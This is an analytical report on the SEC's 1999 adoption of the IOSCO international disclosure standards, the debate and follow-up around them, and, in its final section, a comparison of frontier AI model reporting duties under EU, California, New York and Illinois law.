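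Shearman & Sterling pointed out that the SEC had relaxed its rules in 1993 to remove such periods. The firm objected that the SEC was now reversing itself without showing that anyone had abused the concession. Cravath argued that regulators should not harmonise the age of accounts before their contents. A company selling shares in London could use its home accounts once they were ready, but in New York it also needed a reconciliation, which Sullivan & Cromwell said often took several more weeks.

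The SEC answered that 15 months was in line with other countries' requirements, that companies could usually choose when to sell, and that the reconciliation was not a significant burden for every company. It also expected investors to benefit from more recent figures. These are reasonable points, but they don't fully answer Cravath, because the other countries' deadlines did not have to allow time for an American reconciliation. The SEC adopted the common deadline but kept its own additional requirement, which left companies less time than the same deadline gave them elsewhere.

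It did make some exceptions:

- The 18-month limit remained for certain continuing offers, such as rights offers to existing shareholders, dividend reinvestment plans and the conversion of existing securities. For these offers, the company needed interim accounts only after 12 months.
- A stricter 12-month limit for first public offerings applied only if the company was not already public in any country.
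- The SEC would waive the 12-month limit if no other country imposed it on the company and compliance was impracticable or would cause undue hardship.

#### Changes that did not come from IOSCO

IOSCO wrote the standards for shares that a company lists or sells for cash. The SEC also applied them to bonds, non-cash offers and annual reports, because the old Form 20-F had covered all of these. Cravath thought this extension caused much of the irrelevant disclosure. For instance, a company selling ordinary bonds would have to give five years of dividend history. The SEC accepted part of the criticism and removed the requirements on share capital and dividend arrangements from annual reports and from registrations of securities other than ordinary shares.

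The SEC also made the list of documents a foreign company must attach to its filing more like the list for American companies. Cravath objected that the proposal gave no reason for this change, which had no basis in the IOSCO standards. Some of the additional work for companies therefore came from the SEC's own decisions, although the SEC issued them together with the international standards.

### A new test of American ownership

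The SEC used the same rule to change how a company works out whether it is a foreign private issuer. This change was also separate from the IOSCO standards. A company can lose that status if US residents hold more than half of its voting shares, and the old test relied on the names in the share register. But the register often lists a bank or broker instead of the customer who owns the shares, so US residents who bought through a London bank could count as UK residents.

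Under the new test, the company has to ask these intermediaries how much of its stock they hold for customers in the United States. It also has to count American holdings it learns about from ownership reports or other information it receives. Several commenters said that a worldwide search would be expensive and would find few American holders in many countries. The SEC therefore limited the inquiry to intermediaries in the United States, the company's home country, and the main market for its shares if that is somewhere else.

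Consider a British company whose shares trade mainly in London. It has 100 million voting shares, held as follows:

- US residents hold 40 million in their own names.
- A London bank holds 30 million, half of them for American customers.
- Investors outside the United States hold the remaining 30 million in their own names.

American ownership is 40 per cent under the old test and 55 per cent under the new one, so under the new test the company keeps its status only if its managers, assets and administration are mostly outside the United States. If the bank were in Luxembourg, the company would not have to ask it about its customers, and the figure would stay at 40 per cent unless an ownership report or another source revealed the American holdings.

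The SEC had also proposed to presume that Americans owned all the shares behind a company's American Depositary Receipts, certificates that trade in the United States and represent foreign shares. Shearman & Sterling objected that many foreign investors, particularly in Latin America, also held the certificates. The SEC dropped the presumption.

The firm also objected that many foreign banks and depositaries could not legally identify their account holders. The SEC replied that a company needed only a percentage, not names. If an intermediary could not or would not answer, or charged an unreasonable fee, the company could assume that the customers lived where the intermediary had its main place of business. This assumption makes the test workable, but Americans who hold shares through an uncooperative foreign bank count as foreigners.

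### Should the new form have been optional?

The main dispute was over whether foreign companies should have to use the new form. Cravath wanted the SEC to wait until the world's other significant markets had adopted the IOSCO standards, without material changes, as their only disclosure rules for foreign companies. Otherwise, it argued, companies would face more requirements in the United States and still be unable to use the same document in other markets.

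Cravath and Shearman & Sterling also proposed making the new form optional. A company that expected to save money by using the common items would choose them, and others could keep the old form. Shearman & Sterling called this a "market test" of whether the standards produced any savings. It added that most foreign companies cared more about whether American rules resembled their home country's rules than whether they resembled a third country's. If the American rules were too demanding, a company could avoid the public market by selling securities privately to large investors.

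If the SEC insisted on a compulsory form, Shearman & Sterling wanted it to exempt companies that were already filing. These companies had entered the American market under the old rules and had relied on their concessions.

The SEC rejected all three ideas. It said the new form did not require much more information than the old one, and that many other countries already required the additions. It argued that waiting would not promote harmonisation, whereas quick action by one of the largest markets might encourage other regulators to follow. The year before the rule took effect would also give the SEC time to confirm that the standards had international support.

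The Federation of European Stock Exchanges backed the SEC on the optional form. The adopting release quotes the federation's view that the confusion from two systems would "endanger the very essence of the proposals by IOSCO". The federation also noted that some of the new American requirements matched current or planned rules in most European countries. Its support matters because its members could have gained listings if the American rules had driven companies away.

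The case for delay was weak. IOSCO had offered its standards as an alternative to national rules and had not asked any market to make them its only rules, which was Cravath's condition for other markets. If every large market had set the same condition, none would have moved first. The SEC also had some evidence of support, since the London Stock Exchange had said it would already accept documents based on the standards.

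The case for an optional form was better. In February the SEC had rejected a version in which only companies entering several foreign markets could choose the IOSCO items, because a company might face delays if its plans changed. Shearman & Sterling proposed giving every company the choice, which would have avoided this problem. In September the SEC said any voluntary version would make the system more complex than necessary and would not promote harmonisation at a high level of disclosure.

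A free choice would still have made the forms less useful to investors. One company might name its 5 per cent shareholders while a competitor, using the old form, named only those above 10 per cent. Companies would also tend to choose whichever form suited them, so the proposed market test would measure what companies saved but not what investors lost. But investors gain nothing from a better form if it keeps companies out of the public market. Cravath and Shearman & Sterling gave no figures on how many companies might stay out, and the SEC had none either.

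Exempting existing filers would have been the most damaging option. One commenter estimated that there were more than 1,100 of them, so the new form would at first have applied to only a small minority of foreign companies. The complaint about fairness is stronger for the age of accounts, where the SEC withdrew a concession it had made only six years earlier.

Sullivan & Cromwell instead wanted the SEC to leave out any IOSCO requirement that was stricter than the old form, at least while it was unclear how many other countries would adopt the standards. A company could still write one document to satisfy the strictest country and file it in the United States, because a document may contain more than the law requires. But if every country removed the items it found burdensome, the common list would soon shrink to what all of them already required, and investors would lose the higher standard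 that the Investment Company Institute had welcomed.

On balance, the SEC was right to require a single form. Its argument depended on the claim that this would add little work, which was more convincing for most of the non-financial items than for the new deadlines on accounts.

### What the SEC kept under its own control

The SEC adopted the common text without mutual recognition. The adopting release states this and adds that the SEC would not change how it reviewed and commented on documents. A prospectus that another regulator had approved under the same ten items would therefore still go through the full American review.

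Once adopted, the items became part of US securities law. The SEC said it would interpret and enforce them like its other rules, and that nobody's legal liability would change. Cravath warned that regulators elsewhere might read the same words more narrowly. For example, another country might apply "directors and senior management" to a much smaller group than the SEC would, so that identical requirements produced different disclosures. IOSCO's glossary lets the host country decide whom that term covers.

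The reconciliation to US accounting rules stayed in Items 17 and 18. Auditors also had to follow US auditing standards, though the SEC still accepted some local variations in the wording of their reports. When it announced the rule, the SEC (1999) said that the changes did not affect its accounting requirements for financial statements, and that it would still require separate disclosures on market risk and from specialised industries such as banking and insurance.

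The SEC had called a document based on the common items an "international passport" to the world's capital markets. Sullivan & Cromwell replied that the passport would not be enough, because a company would also have to spend a lot of time and money on "a special U.S. visa". The firm considered the reconciliation the most difficult and expensive part of American compliance, and urged the SEC to study how much investors used it. It suggested that describing the main accounting differences, with figures only for the truly material ones, would protect investors well enough.

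The comparison with a visa fits, because the new form did nothing to reduce what the firm considered the largest cost of complying with the SEC's rules. In the SEC's announcement, Brian Lane, who headed the division that reviews company filings, called the standards only "a good first step" towards such a passport.

### Estimates of the work involved

US law requires agencies to estimate how long their forms take to complete. The SEC's estimates changed considerably between the proposal and the final rule. Each total below is the SEC's figure per filing multiplied by the number of filings it expected.

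| | February 1999 | September 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings a year | 600 | 1,007 |
| Hours per filing | 1,995 | 451 |
| Total hours a year | 1,197,000 | 454,157 |
| One-off transition hours per company | No separate figure | 30 |
| Total transition hours | No separate figure | 30,210 |

The SEC estimated that an average company would need 20 hours to understand the changes and 10 to implement them. Adding these hours to the annual work gives a total of 484,367 hours in the first year, after which the SEC expected the total to return to 454,157.

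In September the SEC said that the earlier figure of 1,995 hours was inaccurate. It had replaced that figure with one based on a total it submitted in 1996 to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal paperwork. The SEC had asked for comments on its estimate and received none.

The estimated annual total fell by more than 60 per cent between the proposal and the final rule, even though the expected number of filings rose by two-thirds. The whole drop came from a lower estimate for each filing. The requirements had barely changed, so the drop is not evidence that the final rule was less work than the proposal. Because the estimate changed this much in seven months, it is a poor guide to what companies spent.

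The estimates are more useful as a record of how much extra work the SEC expected. In February it put the old form at 1,991 hours, so it expected the new one to add no more than 4 hours per filing. In September it expected 30 extra hours at first and none in the long run. Both estimates support the SEC's claim that the change was small, but the SEC produced them itself. They are also averages, and a company whose home country required little disclosure would have had more to do than one that already published most of the information.

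The figures also leave out the main benefit the SEC hoped for. A company that files in New York and London saves time if it can use the same text in both places, but an estimate for Form 20-F does not count the time saved on the London document. Measuring the full saving would require comparing the total cost of a company's documents in every country before and after the change. The SEC described these savings but did not estimate them.

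### The corrections of 2001

The SEC's *International Disclosure Standards; Correction*, dated 11 June 2001, fixed several problems that emerged after companies began using the revised forms. For example, Forms F-2 and F-3 had referred to "Item 10 (The Offer and Listing)", but the offer and listing are in Item 9. The SEC also wrote down its existing practice of accepting two years of audited income and cash flow statements, rather than three, in a company's first registration if its accounts followed US rules. Another correction clarified that the five-year financial summary may have to include figures for a business that preceded the company.

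The correction with the most practical effect concerned the 15-month limit. An instruction in the 1999 form had allowed companies to meet it with audited accounts for less than a full year. The SEC deleted that sentence and said it had been a mistake. The 15-month limit required accounts for a full year, though accounts for part of a year could still satisfy the separate 12-month limit for first public offerings.

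The SEC called all of these changes technical and adopted them without asking for comments, on the grounds that they did not alter the existing requirements. That claim is hard to reconcile with its 1999 proposal, which had suggested that a company could avoid a blackout period by filing its annual accounts early or by preparing audited accounts to a date after the end of its last financial year. A company that had planned to rely on audited half-year accounts could no longer do so. The SEC published the correction less than three weeks before companies with December year ends had to file their first annual reports on the new form.

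## The common text after 1999: use in other countries and later changes

The SEC hoped that adopting the IOSCO standards quickly would encourage other regulators to follow. The London Stock Exchange already planned to write its acceptance of the standards into its listing rules, and the SEC understood that Argentina, Italy and Mexico had adopted them for domestic purposes, which was more than IOSCO had asked for.

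Over the next eighteen months, IOSCO and the lawyer Samuel Wolff each checked what other countries had done. IOSCO asked regulators to describe their own position. Wolff also wrote to regulators, but he compared their answers with the published rules and was much less impressed.

### What regulators told IOSCO

In November 1999 IOSCO sent a survey to the 17 members of its working group on disclosure and accounting, and all of them replied. According to IOSCO's *Report on Implementation of International Disclosure Standards* (2000), 16 of them already accepted documents based on the standards from foreign companies, or had taken steps to do so during 2000. They had gone about it in different ways:

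- Spain and the United Kingdom had changed their rules to let foreign companies use the standards as an option.
- Mexico required both foreign and domestic companies to use them. Italy had brought its listing rules for both groups into line with the standards, without mentioning them by name.
- France and the United States reported rule changes that would take effect during 2000.
- Ontario and Quebec planned new rules for 2000 and would consider individual requests in the meantime.
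- Australia, Belgium, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland said they could accept such documents without changing their rules, for example by using their discretion.

Sweden was the exception. Its regulator said that a document based on the standards would meet most of its requirements, but that companies would have to add information before it could accept the document.

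Half of the 16 favourable answers therefore came from places that relied on powers they already had, although Japan had also amended its forms for foreign companies to bring them closer to the standards. IOSCO had developed the standards through the working group's members, so they were the regulators most likely to answer favourably, and their answers are weak evidence about the rest of IOSCO's membership.

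### What the rulebooks contained

Wolff looked at twenty IOSCO members, including several outside the working group, and did not claim the sample was representative. By early 2001, some of the plans regulators had reported to IOSCO were running late, and some acceptances were hard to find in writing.

| Jurisdiction | What its regulator told IOSCO | What Wolff found by early 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| France | It had changed its rules, with effect during 2000 | The regulator was still consulting on a proposal, which Wolff expected it to adopt in 2001 |
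| Switzerland | It already accepted the standards and would amend its rules during 2000 | The exchange expected its amendments to take effect in 2001 |
| Ontario | It planned new rules for 2000 | Neither the securities commission nor the Toronto exchange had implemented the standards |
| United Kingdom | Foreign companies could choose to use the standards | They gained an exemption from eight paragraphs of the listing rules, and the others still applied |
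| Germany | It accepted the standards without a rule change | The regulator said informally that such a document should generally be enough |
| Japan | It would accept a document that fully met the standards | It would, but the company had to translate the document and put it in the proper Japanese form |
| Australia and Hong Kong | Both accepted the standards without a rule change | Neither had published rules that mentioned the standards |

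Argentina had also made less progress than the SEC had indicated. Its securities commission told Wolff in January 2001 that the standards were mandatory for foreign companies and that it expected to extend them to Argentine companies in about a year. Of the members outside the working group, Israel and Taiwan had not adopted the standards, and India did not allow foreign companies to sell or list shares there. The Johannesburg exchange had rewritten its listing rules in October 2000 to match what it called international best practice. The new rules did not mention IOSCO, and Wolff found them only partly consistent with the IOSCO standards.

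He gave the most credit to the United States, followed by Singapore, Italy, Mexico and Argentina. The Singapore exchange had adopted the standards in March 2000 for both foreign and domestic companies, attaching the IOSCO text to its listing manual. But it required three years of figures instead of the five in IOSCO's Item III, and companies had to describe their financial prospects, which the SEC did not require.

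Neither change broke the agreement, because IOSCO lets a company omit the two earliest years of figures if it tells the host regulator that it could not produce them without unreasonable effort or expense, and it allows countries to ask for a forecast. A company that wrote its document for Singapore would have had to add two years of figures for New York, or explain to the SEC why it could not. It would also have needed legal advice on whether to repeat its forecast in New York.

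Britain had a different problem, because its listing rules covered only part of the market. A company that sold unlisted shares to the British public had to follow separate Treasury regulations, which gave no special treatment to documents based on the standards. Wolff thought the Treasury was unlikely to change these regulations soon because it was not a member of IOSCO.

Wolff called the overall record "mixed at best". Most of the members he examined had not changed their rules, and foreign companies still faced what he called a "hodge-podge" of national requirements. Wolff judged members by whether they had adopted the standards clearly and formally. IOSCO's resolution asked them only to accept documents based on the standards, which a regulator can do by using its discretion.

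For a company planning a sale of shares, his test is more useful. Its lawyers would not have known about an unwritten policy unless they had read IOSCO's report, which Wolff called "somewhat obscure". Even if they had, the regulator could change its mind before the company filed. Wolff also raised the possibility that an investor who loses money might sue if the company omits something that the local rules still require but the IOSCO text does not. A regulator's informal assurance may not help the company in court.

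### The standards in European law

Member states of the European Union already recognised one another's disclosure documents when the standards were introduced. Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, tested this arrangement in June 1999 with the first share offer to ordinary investors in all eleven countries that then used the euro. A second offer in 2000 also covered countries outside the euro area, including Britain and Switzerland.

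Both offers sold out, but Hicks describes how much work they still required. Some countries wanted only the prospectus summary translated, whereas Italy and Spain insisted on all 145 pages. The company spent months negotiating with regulators so it could open the offers everywhere at the same time. It also needed separate marketing timetables, because France, Germany and Italy allowed advertising before the prospectus appeared and some other countries did not. British and Dutch regulators objected to an upward slash in one advertisement because investors might take it for a rising share price. French regulators rejected a television advertisement that showed a man in a car not wearing a seat belt.

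The obstacles were language, timing and advertising, all of which the IOSCO standards leave to the host country. Better agreement on the contents of the prospectus would have done almost nothing to remove them.

European regulators still saw value in a common text. In May 2000 the Forum of European Securities Commissions, a group of 17 regulators with no legal powers, proposed a core document modelled on IOSCO's that would serve as a "European passport". The European Union's Prospectus Directive of 2003 gave the idea legal force by requiring the European Commission to base the detailed contents of a prospectus on international standards, particularly IOSCO's. The directive covered European companies as well as foreign ones, so it probably did more to spread the substance of the 1998 text than all the informal acceptances of 2000.

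The wording started to change as soon as the European Union made it law. The Commission's 2004 regulation required risk factors specific to the company or its industry, under the heading "Risk Factors". This is very close to IOSCO's Item III, except that IOSCO's item covers only risks that make an offer speculative or highly risky. In 2017 the Union replaced the rule with a stricter one that required companies to include only specific and material risks, sort them into categories and put the most material first in each. IOSCO had only encouraged companies to rank their risks. The European rule is arguably better for investors, but a company that had written its risk section from the IOSCO text would have had to reorganise it.

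### Was it an international passport?

IOSCO told the press in May 1998 that a document based on its standards would be an "international passport" for companies raising money in several countries. Hicks devoted his 2001 lecture to this promise and concluded that IOSCO could not keep it.

A passport in this sense requires countries to ask for the same information and to accept a document once another country's regulator has approved it. IOSCO explicitly proposed common disclosure requirements. Hicks thought it had also implicitly proposed mutual acceptance, since a company could not move across borders quickly if every country reviewed its document afresh.

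He saw merit in requiring the same information but doubted that IOSCO had gone far enough. Some regulators had kept their old rules alongside the standards and let companies choose whichever required less. The standards did not settle which accounting rules to use, and they allowed so many national additions that a document accepted in one host country might be rejected in another. Many regulators had also adopted them only for foreign companies, so an investor in Chicago could compare a Dutch company with a Brazilian one more easily than before but might still struggle to compare either with an American competitor.

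Hicks was more pessimistic about regulators accepting one another's approvals. Even if two regulators start with identical wording, each develops its own habits in applying it. The American law firm Rogers & Wells had made this point to the SEC in 1999. The firm said that experienced lawyers can predict which passages the SEC's staff will question, but that reviewers elsewhere will question other things, so the standards "will begin to diverge from jurisdiction to jurisdiction". The firm had also told the SEC that the new Form 20-F would not require significantly different disclosure from the old one, so it was not simply hostile to the project.

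No international body could settle such differences. Hicks gave the extreme example of a company that accurately lists its directors' experience but omits that they all served five years in prison for securities fraud. Any competent regulator would call that document misleading. In less obvious cases regulators could reasonably disagree. Some had decades of court decisions to draw on, while others had very few.

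Even an approved document might not have been enough, because each country also regulates how a company sells its shares. Under the American rules of the time, a company could not make offers before it filed its document. During the SEC's review it could make oral offers, but generally the only written offer it could use was the preliminary prospectus. A brochure that was legal in one country could therefore break the law in another, even if investors in both received the same prospectus.

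The most serious objection concerned trust. Under the US-Canadian recognition scheme, the SEC had agreed to treat a Canadian regulator's approval as final. In the late 1990s some Canadian regulators were short of money and of experienced staff. Canadian companies began to make offers only to American investors, and the regulators at home, especially in Ontario, too often approved the documents without a proper review. SEC staff made spot checks and found serious deficiencies. The scheme nearly collapsed, even though the two countries were neighbours and had chosen each other as partners. Hicks inferred that worldwide recognition was probably unattainable.

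Hicks added, citing the legal scholar Bernard Black, that disclosure rules do little without institutions to enforce them. These include regulators, as well as the accountants, banks, analysts and journalists who have reason to catch a false statement. Hicks thought many markets still lacked these institutions, which made common standards and mutual recognition "unrealistic and unwise objectives" for the time being.

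Hicks lists more radical solutions that other scholars had proposed. Roberta Romano, Stephen Choi and Andrew Guzman wanted companies to choose which country's regulator would govern all their share sales. Merritt Fox wanted each country to regulate its own companies wherever they sold shares. Hal Scott suggested an offshore market with minimal disclosure rules, and Uri Geiger proposed an international super-regulator. Each plan would have required national regulators to give up more control than the IOSCO standards did. Hicks thought IOSCO's plan was arguably the least threatening to them.

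Hicks was right that the standards did not create a passport, and IOSCO brought the criticism on itself by advertising them with that word. But much of his argument is against mutual recognition, and under the text that IOSCO endorsed, each host country keeps its own review. The near-collapse of the Canadian scheme supports that choice. If the SEC had reviewed every Canadian document itself, the weaknesses in Ontario would have delayed companies but would not have left American investors relying on an approval that meant little.

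His point about enforcement does apply to a common template. If two companies answer the same ten items in the same order, investors may assume that both sets of answers are equally reliable, even when only one company's regulator has the staff to check them. This is a reason for investors to be careful, but not a good reason to keep the questions different.

At about the same time, Wolff acknowledged several of the same limits but urged regulators to adopt the standards faster, because agreement on non-financial disclosure would bring them closer to a passport. The two men disagreed more about whether a partial agreement is worth having than about the facts. Partial agreement clearly had some value for a company like the fictional Veldt Pumps, which could use the same description of its business in London and New York.

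### How the text aged

A common text can go out of date because circumstances change or because the countries that adopted it amend their own versions. Circumstances began to change almost at once. In May 2000, Britain moved the power to decide on listings from the London Stock Exchange to a government agency. The Paris, Brussels and Amsterdam exchanges merged that September, with plans for a single set of listing criteria, and Japan created a new financial regulator the same year. Wolff had to explain all of these changes to describe who was now responsible for applying the standards.

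Later changes affected Part II, which summarizes national rules, more than Part I. But Part I also refers to a few national rules by number. For instance, it cites Rule 19.30 of the Hong Kong exchange's listing rules to identify the foreign exchanges that Hong Kong would accept.

In the United States, the SEC has amended Form 20-F several times since its corrections of 2001. Some of the changes concern matters that the 1998 text does not mention, and others alter the common items themselves:

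- In January 2003 the SEC added items on whether a company's audit committee includes a financial expert and whether the company has a code of ethics for its senior officers. Both followed the accounting scandals at Enron and other American companies.
- In April 2005 it made a one-time concession for companies switching to international accounting standards, in the SEC's *First-Time Application of International Financial Reporting Standards* (2005). They could file two years of income and cash flow statements under the new standards, where Part I asks for three.
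- In November 2020 it removed the five-year financial summary, which had been the first part of Item 3.
- In July 2023 it added an item on how companies manage cybersecurity risks.

The SEC had good reasons for each of these changes. Few people in 1998 would have thought to ask a manufacturer about cybersecurity, and investors can now find old accounts online. But the SEC made the changes on its own timetable, as part of wider revisions to American rules. A company that follows the IOSCO text today would include a five-year financial summary that the SEC no longer requires and omit the cybersecurity section that the SEC has added.

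IOSCO has not updated the common standards in the same way. IOSCO's *Recommendations for Secondary Market Disclosure* (2026) reviews the organisation's earlier guidance and still treats the 1998 standards as current, with no mention of a revised edition. The standards have therefore outlasted parts of the national rules that regulators built on them. Without a procedure for revising the common text, a regulator that wants to ask about a new risk has little choice but to act alone, and each time it does, its rules differ a little more from those of other regulators.

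### From standards to principles

In 2005, IOSCO published a consultation report on bonds and other debt, *International Disclosure Principles for Cross-Border Offerings and Listings of Debt Securities*, which it presented as a follow-up to its "detailed" 1998 standards for shares. It issued the final version in 2007. At the time, more companies were selling bonds across borders, and more ordinary investors were buying them.

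A standard in the 1998 style specifies what a company should disclose. It might require the name of every holder of 5 per cent or more of the voting shares and define what counts as holding. A principle describes the kind of information investors should receive, such as the ownership of significant shareholders, and each country sets the threshold and the definitions.

IOSCO said it used principles for flexibility. IOSCO (2005) dealt with "plain vanilla" corporate debt, meaning ordinary bonds, but expected that regulators could adapt principles to a broader range of debt securities. This makes sense, because debt varies more than ordinary shares do. One bond pays fixed interest, another pays according to an index, and a third may be backed by a particular building. A detailed list that suited the first would miss important facts about the others. Mondo Visione, a financial news service, reported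 that IOSCO later also used principles for asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of loans or similar assets.

The new format also had a different purpose. In 1998 IOSCO recommended that its members accept a particular document. According to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, the debt principles are meant to guide regulators who are writing or reviewing their own rules. A regulator can follow them without accepting a document written for another country.

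IOSCO's 2005 announcement did not mention the slow adoption of the share standards, but the principles may have been a response to it. A regulator that would not rewrite its rules to match a detailed text could easily agree to a general one. The move from detailed standards to principles made agreement easier for regulators but less useful to companies. Lawyers can reuse a paragraph drafted from a detailed standard in every country that has adopted the same words, but with a principle they first have to find out how each country has applied it.

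IOSCO took the same approach to the reports that companies publish after their shares start trading, which the 1998 standards had left out. Its 2002 principles dealt mainly with announcements of important events, and its *Principles for Periodic Disclosure by Listed Entities* (2010) covered annual and other regular reports. These later reports matter a great deal to ordinary investors, who in most countries buy shares mainly from other investors and only occasionally in a company's first offering. The 2010 principles called for companies to file their reports with the regulator and make them available to the public "on a timely basis", whereas the 1998 standards give the maximum age of a company's accounts in months.

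In June 2026 IOSCO replaced both sets of principles with the single set of recommendations that left the 1998 standards in place. Its eleven recommendations on annual reports cover many of the same subjects as the ten items, including the company's business, risks, results, major shareholders and dealings with insiders. They also cover market risk, which was not among the common items in 1998. So regulators continued to converge in some areas, even though they did not add market risk to the 1998 text.

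IOSCO wrote the recommendations to allow for differences between jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction still defines which information is material. The word "may" in the explanatory text marks a practice that IOSCO considers good but that not every country follows. This wording at least lets readers tell which parts regulators agree on, much as the division between Part I and Part II did in 1998.

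The SEC and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and other derivatives, objected to a recommendation on sustainability, which includes the effects of climate change on a company. IOSCO left it out of the main text and put it in a separate addendum for "interested jurisdictions", with a note that its inclusion there does not represent the views of the American members. IOSCO had already consulted the public on sustainability disclosures despite American opposition, as Investment Executive's *Over U.S. objection, IOSCO consults on disclosure* reported.

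The addendum served a similar purpose to the old Part II, because it let the other members publish their recommendation without holding up the rest. But Part II mostly contained rules that particular countries already had, while here the members disagreed about what IOSCO should recommend. An objection from one country's regulators was enough to move the subject out of the common text, even though that text is not binding.

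### Did companies save time or money?

IOSCO claims in the introduction to its 2026 recommendations that agreement on disclosure "has enabled issuers to access the global markets more quickly". The introduction gives no figures to support this. The claim also covers more than 25 years of standards, principles and recommendations together, so it is not evidence about the 1998 text in particular.

The early studies were not designed to answer the question either. IOSCO's survey did not ask regulators how many companies had used the standards. Wolff studied the rules, which could show that a common document was permitted but not that anyone had filed one. Deutsche Telekom did use one prospectus in several countries, but it relied on European mutual recognition and could have done this without IOSCO's standards.

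The effect of the standards is hard to measure because other things also changed. Market forces were already making national rules more alike before 1998, as Wolff acknowledged. The European Union made it easier to use one approved prospectus across its member states. In 2007 the SEC stopped requiring a reconciliation from foreign companies that followed international accounting standards.

Suppose that in 1998 Veldt Pumps would have paid $1 million to rewrite its non-financial text for New York and $3 million for the reconciliation. The common items reduce the cost of rewriting to $400,000, and after 2007 the company no longer needs the reconciliation. Its extra cost of coming to New York has fallen by $3.6 million, from $4 million to $400,000, but only $600,000 of that saving comes from the common template. Someone who compared the costs of 1998 with those of 2008 and credited the IOSCO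 standards with the whole difference would overstate their effect by a factor of six.

A fairer test would use the years between 2000 and 2007, when the new Form 20-F was in force and the reconciliation still applied. Singapore had adopted the common items by then and Israel had not. If the standards saved work, the cost of preparing the non-financial part of an American filing should have fallen from its pre-2000 level for companies already listed in Singapore, and fallen less or not at all for similar companies from Israel. The test would need companies' legal bills separated from their accounting bills. It would also have to allow for the shared habits of Israeli and American lawyers, since many Israeli companies had listed in New York without listing at home and already wrote their documents the American way.

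## Frontier AI reporting duties in the EU, California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require almost the same report on each new model, because New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's wording. The European Union requires a longer report, which developers send to a regulator instead of publishing in full. Most of what the states require also appears somewhere in the European documents, so the four jurisdictions already share a core set of requirements, even though no international body negotiated their rules as IOSCO negotiated its ten items. That core is limited, because the state laws require only summaries of the risk assessments and let each developer choose how to measure its own risks.

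### Where the duties come from

The EU's AI Act applies to every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the Union. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act leaves most of the details to a Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter commits the companies that sign it to write a model report, among other things.

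*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the research organisation METR for staff at AI developers, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the Code's signatories. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but it still has to comply with the Act. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a company in this position compare its own measures with the Code's. Such a company may also receive more requests for information, because the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will know less about how it manages risk. The Commission began enforcement in August 2026.

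The first of the three state laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. All developers of such models have some duties, and the law places more on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and some cheaper models derived from larger ones. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds instead and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

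Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the three state laws use "the same core regulatory template".

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 for signatories of the Code; enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
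| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Report on each model | Model report | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Deadline | By the time the model goes on the market | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
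| Who receives it | The AI Office | The public, on the developer's website | The public, on the developer's website | The public, on the developer's website |
| What is public | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The report, with permitted redactions | The report, with permitted redactions | The report, with permitted redactions |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

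The Illinois Act delays only the safety framework and the audit until 2028, so developers appear to owe transparency reports from 2027. A large developer's report must summarise risk assessments made under its safety framework, even though Illinois will not require that framework until 2028. Until then, the developer would probably use the framework it already publishes for California.

The difference in thresholds affects how many models each regime covers. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the strictest European duties but none of the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher, since Epoch AI can count only the models whose training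 compute it can estimate. The European AI Office can also designate a model below its threshold, a power that the three state laws do not give their agencies.

The fines differ even more. A developer with worldwide revenue of $4 billion could face a fine of up to $120 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The state penalty clauses also cover only large frontier developers. A company that trains a model above the threshold but has revenue of less than $500 million must still publish a transparency report, but these clauses set no fine if it doesn't.

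### Who reads the reports

A company that registers shares in the United States writes one document for both the SEC and investors. The AI regimes separate the regulator from other readers, but in opposite ways.

In Europe, a signatory to the Code gives the AI Office its full model report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public receives at most a summary, from which the developer may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken the model's safeguards. The Code lets a developer deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version on time.

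In California, New York and Illinois, the developer publishes its transparency report on its own website, and none of the laws requires it to file a copy with the state. It may redact trade secrets, or details that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. New York and Illinois require the developer to describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

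In all three states, large developers also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, usually every three months. A report due at release would come too late, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. A later section describes a proposed report on internal use that would serve three of the four regimes.

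New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement listing the developer's contacts and owners. A private company must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. IOSCO chose the same 5 per cent threshold for major shareholders in 1998. For a publicly traded company, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

None of the four regimes requires a regulator to approve the model report before release. Separate reviews could force a company to change its share prospectus in one country but not in another. AI developers avoid such reviews, so a common text would be easier to keep identical. After release, the AI Office can still request more information, and a state attorney general can sue over a missing or misleading report.

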